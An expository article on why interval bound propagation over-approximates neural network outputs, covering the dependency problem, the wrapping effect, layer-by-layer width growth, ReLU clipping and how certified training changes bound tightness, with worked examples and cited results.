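# The dependency problem and the wrapping effect in interval bounds for neural networks

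## Interval bounds and the two ways they become too wide

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Each operation uses the lower and upper limits of its operands to compute limits for its result. This is useful when an input is known only approximately, or when someone wants a proof about every input in a range, not just the inputs they tested. For a neural network, the method starts with a range for each input and ends with a range for each output. The true outputs always lie inside the computed ranges, but those ranges are often much wider than necessary. The extra width comes from two closely related effects, the dependency problem and the wrapping effect.

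### Intervals, boxes and the guarantee

Write [a, b] for the set of all real numbers from a to b, endpoints included. Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derives the arithmetic from elementary facts about inequalities:

- The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] runs from a + c to b + d.
- Subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives the interval from a − d to b − c.
- The product of the two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the numbers ac, ad, bc and bd.
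- The reciprocal of [a, b] runs from 1/b to 1/a, provided that the interval does not contain zero.

*A Lucid Interval* (Hayes, 2003) gives the example of a surveyor who knows that a field is 68 to 72 metres long and 49 to 51 metres wide. Its area is therefore between 3,332 and 3,672 square metres.

An interval [a, b] also has a centre, (a + b)/2, and a radius, which is half its width. Multiplying an interval by a constant c multiplies its radius by |c|. Adding or subtracting two intervals adds their radii, so subtraction never makes an interval narrower.

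A box bounds several quantities at once by giving each coordinate its own interval, independent of the others. The interval hull of a set is the smallest box that contains it. For example, the hull of a disc of radius 1 around the origin is the square [−1, 1]².

Each basic operation returns the exact range of its result as long as its operands vary independently. A chain of operations may return an interval wider than the true range. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, evaluates x(x − 1) for x in [0, 1] and gets [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], while the true range is [−1/4, 0]. The computed interval still always contains the true range. This guarantee is called soundness, and Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, describe it as the property that nearly all applications depend on. Computers can store only finitely many numbers, so the computed endpoints have rounding errors. Programs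 keep the guarantee by rounding every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up.

An interval can be very wide and still have zero excess width, which is the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true range. Moore gives the example of the recurrence Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁, starting from I₀ = 0.632... The correct value of I₇ is about 0.112, but if I₀ is known only to two digits, as [0.63, 0.64], interval arithmetic gives [−39.6, 10.8]. Each step multiplies the uncertainty by n, so the initial width of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 7! = 50.4, exactly the width of the result. Starting values in [0.63, 0.64] lead to every number in that final interval, so its width comes entirely from the problem's sensitivity to I₀.

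### What a bound on a network is for

A feed-forward network passes its inputs through a sequence of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values it receives and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. All of these operations have interval versions (the ReLU of [a, b] is [max(0, a), max(0, b)]), so a box of inputs can be propagated through the network layer by layer, a procedure called interval bound propagation (IBP).

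Interval bounds are usually computed to prove that a property holds for every input in the box. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, consider cases such as an aircraft collision-avoidance network, where the property might be that the network never advises a turn towards an approaching aircraft, for any speed and angle of that aircraft within stated limits. For an image classifier, the property might be that no small change to the pixels changes the label. Testing can find violations of such a property but cannot prove that there are none.

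In their toy example, a network receives the distance x of an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x + 3y), another computes ReLU(x − y), and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. Any steering angle below 7 is unsafe. IBP bounds the first neuron by [11, 27] and the second by [0, 5], which bounds the output by [6, 27]. The lower limit is below 7, so IBP cannot prove the network safe. Working through the cases x ≥ y and x < y by hand gives a true range of [8, 26], so the network is in fact safe.

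Loose bounds typically do harm by leaving safe networks without a proof of safety. They never certify an unsafe network, because they are still sound.

### The dependency problem

The simplest case is x − x with x in [0, 1]. The answer is 0 for every x, but the subtraction rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the two intervals, so it gives the same result for x − y, where y is a separate variable in [0, 1]. Moore states the general principle that direct evaluation of an expression gives the range it would have if every occurrence of a variable were a different variable. The dependency problem is the excess width that arises when interval arithmetic treats related quantities as if they varied independently.

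The dependency problem also occurs in multiplication and division. Hayes points out that multiplying [−2, 2] by itself gives [−4, 4], although no real number has a negative square, and that evaluating 2x/x for x in [2, 4] gives [1, 4], even though the answer is always 2.

In a network, the repeated variable is harder to see because its occurrences are spread across different neurons' formulas. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an input x in [0, 1] that feeds two neurons, one computing 2x and the other −x, whose outputs a third neuron adds. The network computes 2x − x = x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for the first neuron and [−1, 0] for the second, and their sum is [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range.

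The factor of three comes from cancellation between paths, which interval arithmetic does not account for. Suppose an input of width w reaches a neuron along several linear paths with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. The paths together contribute a true width of |c₁ + c₂ + ...|·w, but interval arithmetic gives (|c₁| + |c₂| + ...)·w. Here the coefficients are 2 and −1, so the true width is |2 − 1|·w = w and the computed width is (2 + 1)·w = 3w. The two expressions agree when all the coefficients have the same sign, so repeating an input in such a sum does not by itself widen the bounds. For example, a network that computed 2x + x would get the exact range [0, 3].

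Alefeld and Mayer cite a theorem of Moore's that a continuous function has no excess width if each variable occurs only once in its expression. So if there is excess width, some variable must occur more than once.

The steering network is an example. Its computed lower limit is 11 − 5 = 6. The first neuron outputs 11 only at x = 4, y = 1, and the second outputs 5 only at x = 6, y = 1. The intruder's distance x cannot be both 4 and 6, so the network never outputs 6. Wang and colleagues get the correct lower limit, 8, by carrying formulas in x and y through the network instead of numbers.

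### The wrapping effect

Now take the square [−1, 1]² and turn it through 45 degrees about its centre. A point (x1, x2) moves to (u, v), where u = (x1 − x2)/√2 and v = (x1 + x2)/√2. The square now stands on one corner, and its corners lie on the axes at distance √2 from the centre. Boxes have sides parallel to the axes, so the smallest box around the turned square is [−√2, √2]². Its radius is √2 times the old one and its area is double, though the set inside has only turned. (Kearfott, who illustrates the effect with a similar picture, gives √2 as the ratio of the areas. For a square turned through 45 degrees it is the ratio of the sides.)

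Suppose the computation keeps only the box, rotates it another 45 degrees, and boxes the result again. The radius is now 2. After eight such rotations, the original square is back at [−1, 1]², but the computed box has radius (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the area. Doing all eight rotations first and boxing the set once at the end would give no excess width. The wrapping effect is the excess width that accumulates because each step of a computation replaces a set with its interval hull.

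Smaller turns make the final box wider, even though each one tilts the square less. A turn through a small angle θ multiplies the radius by cos θ + sin θ, which is roughly 1 + θ, and a full circle takes 2π/θ such turns. With one-degree turns, the radius grows by a factor of about 480 over the circle, and as the turns shrink further the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. Turns of 90 degrees do not widen the box, because they leave the square aligned with the axes.

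### One loss, once or many times over

The turned square also shows how the two effects are connected. In the first turn, u and v each contain x1 and x2 only once, so interval arithmetic finds both ranges exactly. But the resulting box does not keep the relation between u and v. It includes the corner u = v = √2, which a point could reach only if x1 were 2, outside the original square.

The bounds become too wide at the second rotation. One of the new coordinates is (u + v)/√2, which equals x1 and has true range [−1, 1]. In the original variables it is (x1 − x2)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2, where x2 occurs twice with opposite signs. As with x − x, interval arithmetic misses the cancellation, and on u and v it returns [−2, 2]. The dependency problem widens the bounds when a single evaluation combines related quantities, and the wrapping effect repeats this widening each time the result is enclosed in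 a new box, because each step starts from the box that the previous step widened.

A very small network contains the whole mechanism. Let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2

The first layer applies the same 45-degree rotation as before, combined with a reflection and a scaling by √2. The pairs (z1, z2) fill a tilted square of area 8, which IBP replaces with the box [−2, 2]², of area 16. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both have the interval [0, 2], so y1 gets [0, 4] and y2 gets [−2, 2].

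The computed interval is exact for y2 but twice as wide as it should be for y1, whose true range is [0, 2]. When z1 and z2 are both positive, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2, and when only one is positive, y1 equals that one. Both intervals come from the same box for h1 and h2 but use different corners. The computed maximum of y1 is at h1 = h2 = 2, which no input reaches, while the extremes of y2 are at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) reach. Whether losing a relation between values widens the bounds therefore depends on how the next layer combines those values.

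### Origin in the work of Ramon Moore

Several people invented interval arithmetic independently. Hayes lists Rosalind Cicely Young, who published rules for calculating with intervals in 1931, and Paul Dwyer, who had digital computation in mind in 1951. A few years later, Mieczyslaw Warmus in Poland, Teruo Sunaga in Japan and Ramon Moore in the United States developed the essential ideas at almost the same time.

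Moore, who was working at Lockheed, had the most influence. In *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, Hansen (2001) dates the idea to the spring of 1958, a first report on a computer implementation to January 1959, and Moore's Stanford doctoral dissertation to November 1962. Hansen also credits Moore with recognizing and naming the wrapping effect. In *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)*, Hansen, Walster and colleagues (2016) call Moore's *Interval Analysis* (1966) the first systematic book on the subject and add that Moore's first general-purpose interval program solved ordinary differential equations.

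That choice of problem probably explains why wrapping was noticed so early. A program that follows a trajectory with guaranteed bounds advances in short time steps. In each step, the equation carries a box of possible states into a tilted or bent region, and the program must put a new box around that region before it can continue. A long trajectory takes many steps, and Kearfott notes that the overestimation grows exponentially from step to step if the algorithm ignores the effect. Moore observes that the bounds can become arbitrarily wide when the region is a rigidly rotating rectangle.

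Moore had measurements too. In one test the equations were y1′ = y2 and y2′ = −y1, whose solutions circle the origin at constant speed, so that a set of starting points turns without changing size. Between x = 3 and x = 9 the error bounds nevertheless grew by a factor of 420. The small-step estimate for a turn of 6 radians is e⁶, or about 403, so re-boxing a rotating set is enough to explain nearly all of the growth. (Moore reduced it with coordinates that move along with the solution.)

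### Differences in terminology

Not all authors classify the sources of overestimation in the same way. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, distinguishes three. Wrapping comes from long sequences of nested operations on a limited number of variables. Cancellation comes from sums and differences whose result is much smaller than their operands, because the interval widths add up even though the values cancel. Dependence is the multiple occurrence of a variable, with or without wrapping or cancellation, so both are special forms of it. In this scheme x − x is a case of cancellation, while most other authors would give it as the standard example of dependency.

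Wrapping is usually pictured as a tilted set enclosed in an upright box. Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, instead link it to the numerical stability of the interval method, so reducing wrapping means finding a more stable way to advance the solution. Wang and colleagues, writing about networks, attribute the looseness of plain interval propagation to the dependency problem and have no separate term for how that looseness builds up over layers.

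For networks, the most important difference between authors' definitions of "wrapping" is how broad they are. Neumaier reports that the term traditionally applies only to processes that repeatedly update a state of fixed dimension, as in a differential equation solver. Under that definition, a feed-forward network whose layers differ in size would have no wrapping effect. Neumaier drops the restriction, partly to cover the similar blow-up of bounds in Gaussian elimination. The wider definition clearly includes deep networks, because they have many nested layers that are all functions of the same few inputs.

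## How box widths grow through affine layers

Affine layers, which do most of a network's arithmetic, compute weighted sums of their inputs and add constants. IBP bounds each output of a single affine layer exactly. Excess width first appears when a second layer takes the first layer's box as input, and with typical untrained weights it grows multiplicatively with each further layer.

### The rule for one layer

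An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. Let x lie in a box with centre c and radius r, both vectors with one entry per input. Write each input as xⱼ = cⱼ + dⱼ, where the deviation dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i is then

zᵢ = (Wc + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ

The first term is fixed. The sum is largest when every deviation has its maximum size and the same sign as its weight, which gives Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Reversing all the deviations gives the smallest value, the negative of the largest. So the layer moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

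Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, note that this form takes two matrix multiplications per layer, while carrying lower and upper limits takes four. Bounding a whole network therefore takes about as much computation as running it twice. ReLUs are simpler to apply to limits, so programs convert between the two forms. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, writes the same rule with limits. The lower limit of an output combines positive weights with the lower limits of the inputs and negative weights with the upper limits.

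Each output interval is exact, because some corner of the input box reaches each end of it. But as with the turned square, the output box includes combinations of outputs that no input produces. This happens whenever two outputs depend on the same input of nonzero radius, since at least one corner of their joint box would require that input to be at both ends of its interval at once. The box equals the true joint set only if each input of nonzero radius affects at most one output, as in a layer that only rescales or reorders its inputs.

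### Two layers and the signs of their paths

Suppose a second affine layer follows the first with no ReLU in between, and let W₁ and W₂ be their weight matrices. Applying the rule twice, as IBP does, gives the radius |W₂||W₁|r. Together the layers form a single affine map with matrix W₂W₁, so the exact radius is |W₂W₁|r. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove the same for deep linear networks, which can have any number of layers but no activation functions. IBP multiplies the absolute values of all the matrices, while the exact radius uses the absolute value of their product. Both methods give the same centre, so IBP loses precision only in the radius.

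Entry (i, j) of W₂W₁ is a sum of products, one for each hidden neuron, and each product is the weight of one path from input j to output i. The earlier rule for paths therefore applies to each entry, so |W₂||W₁| and |W₂W₁| are equal at (i, j) exactly when all the nonzero products in that sum have the same sign.

Without its ReLU, the example network applies the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) twice. It computes y1 = 2·x1 and y2 = 2·x2, so both outputs have a true radius of 2, but IBP gives 4 for each. The two paths from x1 to y1 both have weight 1, so IBP correctly adds 2 to the radius of y1. The two paths from x2 to y1 have weights 1 and −1, which cancel, but IBP sums their absolute values and adds another 2. Half of the computed radius of y1 therefore comes from an input that has no effect on it.

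Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP gives the exact hull of the outputs for every input box. Networks with only non-negative weights have this property because taking absolute values leaves their weights unchanged, but they are much less expressive. Networks with negative weights can have it too, but only if the signs meet a strict condition. Suppose a two-layer linear network is propagation invariant and all its weights are nonzero. Then all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign as their sum, which is an entry of W₂W₁. For any two inputs and two outputs, four paths pass through each hidden neuron. Multiplying the weights along all four paths uses each of the neuron's four weights twice, so the product is positive. The four corresponding entries of W₂W₁ must therefore also have a positive product, which means any three of their signs determine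 the fourth.

For a network with d inputs and d outputs, this leaves a free choice of only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, for example 199 out of 10,000 when d is 100. It also means that flipping the signs of suitable inputs, hidden neurons and outputs makes all the network's weights non-negative. Any two outputs then respond to every input in the same direction, or to every input in opposite directions. For an image classifier, this severe restriction would mean that either every pixel that raises the score for "cat" also raises the score for "dog", or every such pixel lowers it. With more than two layers, more paths have to agree in sign.

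### Growth with random weights

In a network with random weights, paths differ in sign nearly everywhere. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this widens IBP's bounds for orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Each row of a random orthogonal n × n matrix is a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions. The row's n entries have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πn)), so their absolute values add up to about √(2n/π), or 0.80√n. IBP multiplies the radius of a cube by this factor at every layer. The radius of the true hull grows by the factor only once, however many layers there are, because a product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal.

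For n = 100 the factor is about 8. After five layers, an input box of radius 1 has grown to a computed radius of about 32,000, while the true radius is still about 8. (Krukowski and colleagues give the variance of a row's sum as about 1 + 1/π. Recomputing it gives 1 − 3/π, or 0.045, so in large layers nearly every row is close to the average.)

Some orthogonal matrices, such as those that only reorder the inputs, do not increase the radius. The largest possible factor is √n, which the 45-degree rotation reaches in two dimensions. A random orthogonal matrix typically multiplies the radius by about 0.8√n. The volume grows far more. Rotating a 100-dimensional cube leaves its volume unchanged, but the hull of the rotated cube is typically about 8 times as wide in every dimension, so it has roughly 10⁹⁰ times the volume.

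Practitioners often start training from independent Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, or 2/√(πn). Summing n of them gives a growth factor of 2√(n/π), about 1.13√n. This is √2 times the factor for orthogonal layers. A linear layer with these weights also lengthens a typical vector by √2, so after the first layer the true range grows by about √2 per layer, and the remaining factor of 0.80√n is excess width.

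In a ReLU network each factor is smaller by half on average, because the ReLU cuts off part of each interval. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured the growth from one layer to the next in an untrained seven-layer convolutional network, with the halving included:

| Initial weights | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier (uniform) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 45.25 |
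| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 72.22 |
| Gaussian, variance 2/n | 2.93 | 13.54 | 102.13 |
| Shi and colleagues' own | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The value of 9.58 for orthogonal weights is almost exactly half of √(2n/π) for n = 576, so the measurement agrees with the theorem of Krukowski and colleagues.

The last row uses Gaussian weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which Shi and colleagues chose to make the average growth factor exactly 1. This stabilizes training, but the bounds remain as loose as before relative to the values they enclose. At n = 576, these weights shrink a typical signal to about a fourteenth of its size at each layer, and they reduce the growth of the boxes by the same factor. A constant computed width therefore doesn't mean that the bounds are tight.

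### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the looseness with propagation tightness, the true radius of an output divided by its IBP radius. A value of 1 means the bound is exact, and a value near 0 means almost all of its width is excess. The example network without its ReLU has a tightness of 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor, so the tightness does not change.

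For a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights, they derive a tightness of about √(π/(2n)), where n is now the number of hidden neurons. As in a random walk, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the absolute value of the sum of n path weights grows only like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to n. With 500 hidden neurons the tightness is 0.056, so the box is about 18 times too wide. The reciprocal of the tightness, √(2n/π), is the same factor as for orthogonal layers.

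Mao and colleagues also prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with depth. If t is the two-layer tightness for the narrowest hidden layer, the tightness of L layers is at most t^⌊L/2⌋. This bound is loose because the proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the loss within each pair. For five layers of width 100, it implies boxes at least 64 times too wide, while the orthogonal calculation gives a factor of about 4,000.

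ReLU networks need a modified definition of tightness, since computing their true ranges is generally intractable. In a very small box around an input, no neuron switches between on and off, so the network acts as an affine map on that box. The local tightness at that input is the tightness of this affine map, and computing it requires only the weights and the list of active neurons. In large two-layer networks with random weights, local tightness is √2 times the value for the linear network, because only half of the hidden neurons are active, leaving fewer paths to cancel.

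Local tightness could be inaccurate for larger boxes, where neurons switch. Mao and colleagues checked this by computing the true ranges of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits with an exact but much slower optimization method. The local value was off by at most about 0.5 per cent for perturbations up to the size used in training (0.05, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), and by 2.2 per cent at twice that size. For a network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it overestimated the true tightness by about 1.2 per cent. These errors are negligible next to differences of a factor of ten or a thousand, so local tightness is a good diagnostic, at least for perturbations of this size.

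### What training changes

The predictions for random weights describe a network before training, and training can greatly change its tightness. Mao and colleagues trained the same four-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with several methods, all for perturbations of up to 2/255 of the pixel range. Adversarial training (PGD) searches for harmful perturbations and trains on them without computing bounds. COLT trains with tighter bounds than IBP's, IBP-R adds a mild IBP-based penalty, and SABR propagates boxes that cover only a small part of the permitted perturbations. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation.

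| Training method | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | not reported |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |

(The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.)

IBP bounds are about a thousand times too wide on the adversarially trained network, but only about 25 per cent too wide on the IBP-trained network. Gowal and colleagues had already observed that networks trained with IBP adapt so that its normally loose bounds become tight. Good IBP results on an IBP-trained network are therefore no evidence that IBP will work on a network trained another way.

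The adaptation lowers accuracy, as expected from the restriction on signs. The tightest network in the table has the lowest ordinary and certified accuracy. COLT and IBP-R certify more images with far lower tightness, which is possible because the certified accuracies come from stronger verification methods than IBP. At the larger perturbation of 8/255, the tightness of the IBP-trained network rises to 0.977, and SABR's is 0.950. SABR certifies 31.2 per cent of images there, against 26.7 for COLT and 27.9 for IBP-R, so strong pressure towards tightness seems to help for large perturbations.

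Mao and colleagues partly explain why IBP training raises tightness. They prove that, in deep linear networks, a small weight update that lowers the extra loss due to the box also raises tightness or leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes, among other things, that all entries of the weight product have the same tightness and that the true radii change much less than the computed ones when the weights change. Because these assumptions are strong, the measurements are better evidence than the theorem.

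Width and depth also have different effects once a network is trained with IBP. Before training, a wider or deeper network has looser bounds, and depth loosens them more. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and found that the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers. Tightness fell quickly up to that depth, then rose again while certified accuracy dropped, which suggests that IBP training had to restrict the deeper networks more heavily to keep their bounds usable. Extra width kept improving certified accuracy, with diminishing returns. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803 but raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits from 67.7 to 79.9 per cent.

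A narrow layer can itself widen boxes. Suppose the data vary in only k of d directions, and a linear network compresses each data point to k numbers and then reconstructs it exactly. A box around a data point also contains points that differ from it in the other d − k directions, and if the k directions are random, compression mixes these deviations into all coordinates. For k = 100 and a very large d, the exact hull of the output has about 8 times the radius of the input box, and the IBP box has about 64 times. A layer of the full width d could pass every box through without widening it.

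### Finding and removing the excess width

Diagnosing a loose bound starts with recording the computed radius at every layer next to an estimate of the true radius. Krukowski and colleagues estimate the output radius by running 1,000 random points from the input box through the network and taking the smallest box that contains the results. The true range is at least as wide as this sampled box and at most as wide as the computed one. Most of the excess width arises at the layer where the ratio of computed to sampled radius jumps.

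Random sampling can badly underestimate the true range when there are many inputs. For a neuron that sums 100 inputs from [−1, 1], each with weight 1 or −1, the true radius is 100, but the most extreme of 1,000 random points typically reaches only about 19. It is better to test the corner of the input box that maximizes the neuron's linear approximation, which can be found from the signs of the gradient. Without ReLUs, this corner gives the exact maximum. In the first affine layer, the computed radius must match the one found from such corners, or the code has an error. Local tightness is also a useful check because it does not rely on sampling from the box.

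Hidden-layer bounds matter even when they are only an intermediate result. Tsay considers networks inside larger optimization problems, where the solver uses the interval of every hidden neuron and wide intervals slow it down. Penalizing wide intervals and related quantities in the training loss cut solution times by up to four orders of magnitude.

The simplest remedy is to merge adjacent affine operations before bounding them. If no nonlinear function separates two layers, they can be merged into a single layer with weights W₂W₁ and constants W₂b₁ + b₂, which changes the radius from |W₂||W₁|r to |W₂W₁|r. In the compression example, merging the two layers reduces the radius from 64 times to 8 times that of the input box. Merging also helps with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a linear layer contributes −0.5·x to a neuron and the skip connection adds x, bounding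 the two terms separately gives 1.5 times the radius of x, while merging them first gives 0.5 times.

Merging does not always help. A trained batch normalization layer multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed number and adds a constant. Merging it into a neighbouring affine layer leaves the radius unchanged because it does not add separate paths together. Merging can also turn two small matrices into one large one, which makes the bounds slower to compute. For a guarantee that accounts for rounding, the bounds must also cover the rounding errors in the merged matrix.

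The last layer of a classifier can nearly always be merged with the subtraction used to compare scores. To prove that the true class t beats another class i, it is enough to show that yₜ − yᵢ, the difference of their scores, stays positive. Bounding the scores separately and then subtracting gives a radius of (|wₜ| + |wᵢ|)r, where wₜ and wᵢ are the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. Gowal and colleagues instead treat the difference as the output, with weights wₜ − wᵢ, which gives a radius of |wₜ − wᵢ|r. Where the two rows have weights of the same sign, those weights partly cancel. This requires computing one extra row of weights per competing class.

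In the example network with its ReLUs, IBP gives the intervals [0, 4] for y1 and [−2, 2] for y2. Subtracting them gives [−2, 6] for y1 − y2, which doesn't settle whether y1 can fall below y2. Substituting y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2 before computing bounds gives y1 − y2 = 2·h2, whose exact range is [0, 4], so y1 is never smaller than y2.

Researchers now include bounding score differences in the definition of IBP for classifiers, for example in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). (In describing the first layer, the paper calls |W|·ε the edge length of the box, but for inputs that vary by up to ε in either direction, this is the radius, or half the edge length.) Mao and colleagues prove that the network is robust on the box if and only if the exact bounds on the score differences all have the right sign. IBP bounds may be too loose to show whether it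 is robust. In Mao and colleagues' two-layer example, the competing score is always at least 0.3 below the true class's score, but the IBP bound allows it to be 0.6 above. Merging the last layer with the score subtraction removes the loss from only that pair of affine operations, because a ReLU between two layers prevents them from being combined into a single matrix.

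## What ReLU clipping does to the bounds

In IBP, a ReLU adds no excess width and often removes some. The bounds loosen in the affine layer that follows. When they are too wide, some neurons appear able to switch on or off even though no input in the box makes them switch.

### The interval rule for a ReLU

Let [l, u] be the interval that IBP computes for a neuron's weighted sum z. The interval for the output h = ReLU(z) depends on where zero lies:

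| Neuron | Condition | Interval for h | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | l ≥ 0 | [l, u] | u − l |
| Always inactive | u ≤ 0 | [0, 0] | 0 |
| Unstable | l < 0 < u | [0, u] | u |

Active and inactive neurons are both stable, meaning that the ReLU is a single linear function over the whole input box, h = z for active neurons and h = 0 for inactive ones. For an unstable neuron, the computed interval does not determine which function applies.

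All three rows come from applying the ReLU to both limits. This gives the exact range because the ReLU is continuous and never decreases as z increases. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the same rule for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot widen an interval or increase its excess width. An unstable neuron keeps the fraction u/(u − l) of its width, which is half if the interval is symmetric about zero. For example, [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2], and its centre moves from 0 to 1.

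The endpoint rule is also exact for a whole box. Each ReLU acts on one coordinate, so a ReLU layer turns a box into another box, and the rule gives exactly that box.

The box discards the relation between z and h. The pairs (z, h) lie on a bent line, but the box allows every combination of z in [l, u] with h in [0, u]. For a symmetric interval, this rectangle has four times the area of the smallest triangle around the bent line. Methods with sloped bounds use that triangle or something close to it. Losing the relation loosens the bounds only when a later layer combines h with other values that depend on the same inputs.

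### The example network in full

In the example network, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 together fill the tilted square |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The ReLUs leave points with two positive coordinates unchanged and move every other point onto the two edges of that quarter that lie along the axes. The true pairs (h1, h2) therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2).

IBP replaces the triangle with the box [0, 2]², which has twice its area. No input reaches the half of the box around the corner (2, 2). IBP's maximum for y1 = h1 + h2 is at that corner, so it computes 4 when the true maximum is 2. The extremes of y2 = h1 − h2 are at corners that the triangle shares with the box, so only y1 loses precision.

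The loss occurs in y1, even though both of its second-layer weights are positive, because cancellation depends on the signs of whole paths. The input x2 enters z1 with weight 1 and z2 with weight −1. When x1 = 1 and x2 rises from −1 to 1, h1 = 1 + x2 rises from 0 to 2, h2 = 1 − x2 falls from 2 to 0, and y1 stays at 2. IBP adds the maxima of h1 and h2, although they occur at opposite values of x2.

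Comparing the network with its linear version, which has no ReLUs, isolates the effect of clipping:

| Output | True range | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|
| y1 without ReLUs | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| y1 with ReLUs | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| y2 without ReLUs | [−2, 2] | [−4, 4] |
| y2 with ReLUs | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

Clipping halves the excess width of y1 and removes that of y2. Without ReLUs, the computed maximum of y2 requires z1 = 2 and z2 = −2 together, which no input produces. With ReLUs, z2 = −2 has the same effect as z2 = 0, and the input (1, 1) produces z1 = 2 and z2 = 0.

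Published examples follow the same pattern as y1. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) gives a small network with a computed upper limit of 5. The output would reach 5 only if one hidden neuron had the value 5 and another the value 6, but no input produces both values.

### Limits on what IBP can prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for some very simple classification tasks, IBP loses precision that matters on every network that performs the task, even though each ReLU step is exact.

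One example has points at 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer must output the exact label at each point and the correct sign everywhere within a distance α of it. For α below 1, such networks exist for any number of points. But with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points or more, IBP cannot prove that any of these networks meets the requirement. When α is 0.5, IBP fails with as few as nine points.

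The reason is that a hidden neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x. For the output to turn back, another neuron with the opposite slope has to switch on. Suppose the output zigzags between −1 and 1 with slopes of 1 and −1. Each turn then requires a new neuron with a slope of 2 or −2. After ten turns, the true slope is still 1 or −1, but the absolute slopes of the active neurons add up to 1 + 10 × 2 = 21, and IBP uses that sum. Neurons that switch on as x decreases can produce some of the turns, but the theorem shows that they cannot stop the sum from growing.

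Most of the neurons in this sum are stable, so the loss comes from cancellation between active neurons, not from clipping. Adding layers does not remove the limit either. Mirman and colleagues show that every ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line has a true robustness property that IBP cannot prove.

### Neurons that only appear unstable

Suppose the example network has a third layer with a neuron that computes ReLU(y1 − 3). Since y1 lies in [0, 2], the neuron's weighted sum lies in [−3, −1] and its output is always 0. IBP uses the interval [0, 4] for y1, so it computes [−3, 1] for the sum and [0, 1] for the output. The neuron is an example of false instability because it is stable, but the interval computed for its sum contains both negative and positive values.

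The neuron ReLU(y1 − t), with threshold t, is inactive whenever t ≥ 2, but IBP can prove this only when t ≥ 4. IBP never classifies an unstable neuron as stable, because the computed interval contains the true range.

Clipping reduces the excess width in this case, from 2 before the ReLU to 1 after it. But the neuron's true output is always zero, so it should contribute nothing to later layers. If the next layer multiplies this output by 10, the neuron adds 10 to the width of the next interval. That extra width can make more neurons appear unstable.

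False instability also affects neurons that are always active. The neuron ReLU(3 − y1) has a true input range of [1, 3], but IBP computes [−1, 3]. Suppose a later neuron adds y1 to this neuron's output. The sum is (3 − y1) + y1 = 3 for every input, but IBP adds [0, 3] and [0, 4] to get [0, 7]. If the bounds had shown that the neuron was always active, a program could have dropped the ReLU, merged the affine operations and found the exact value.

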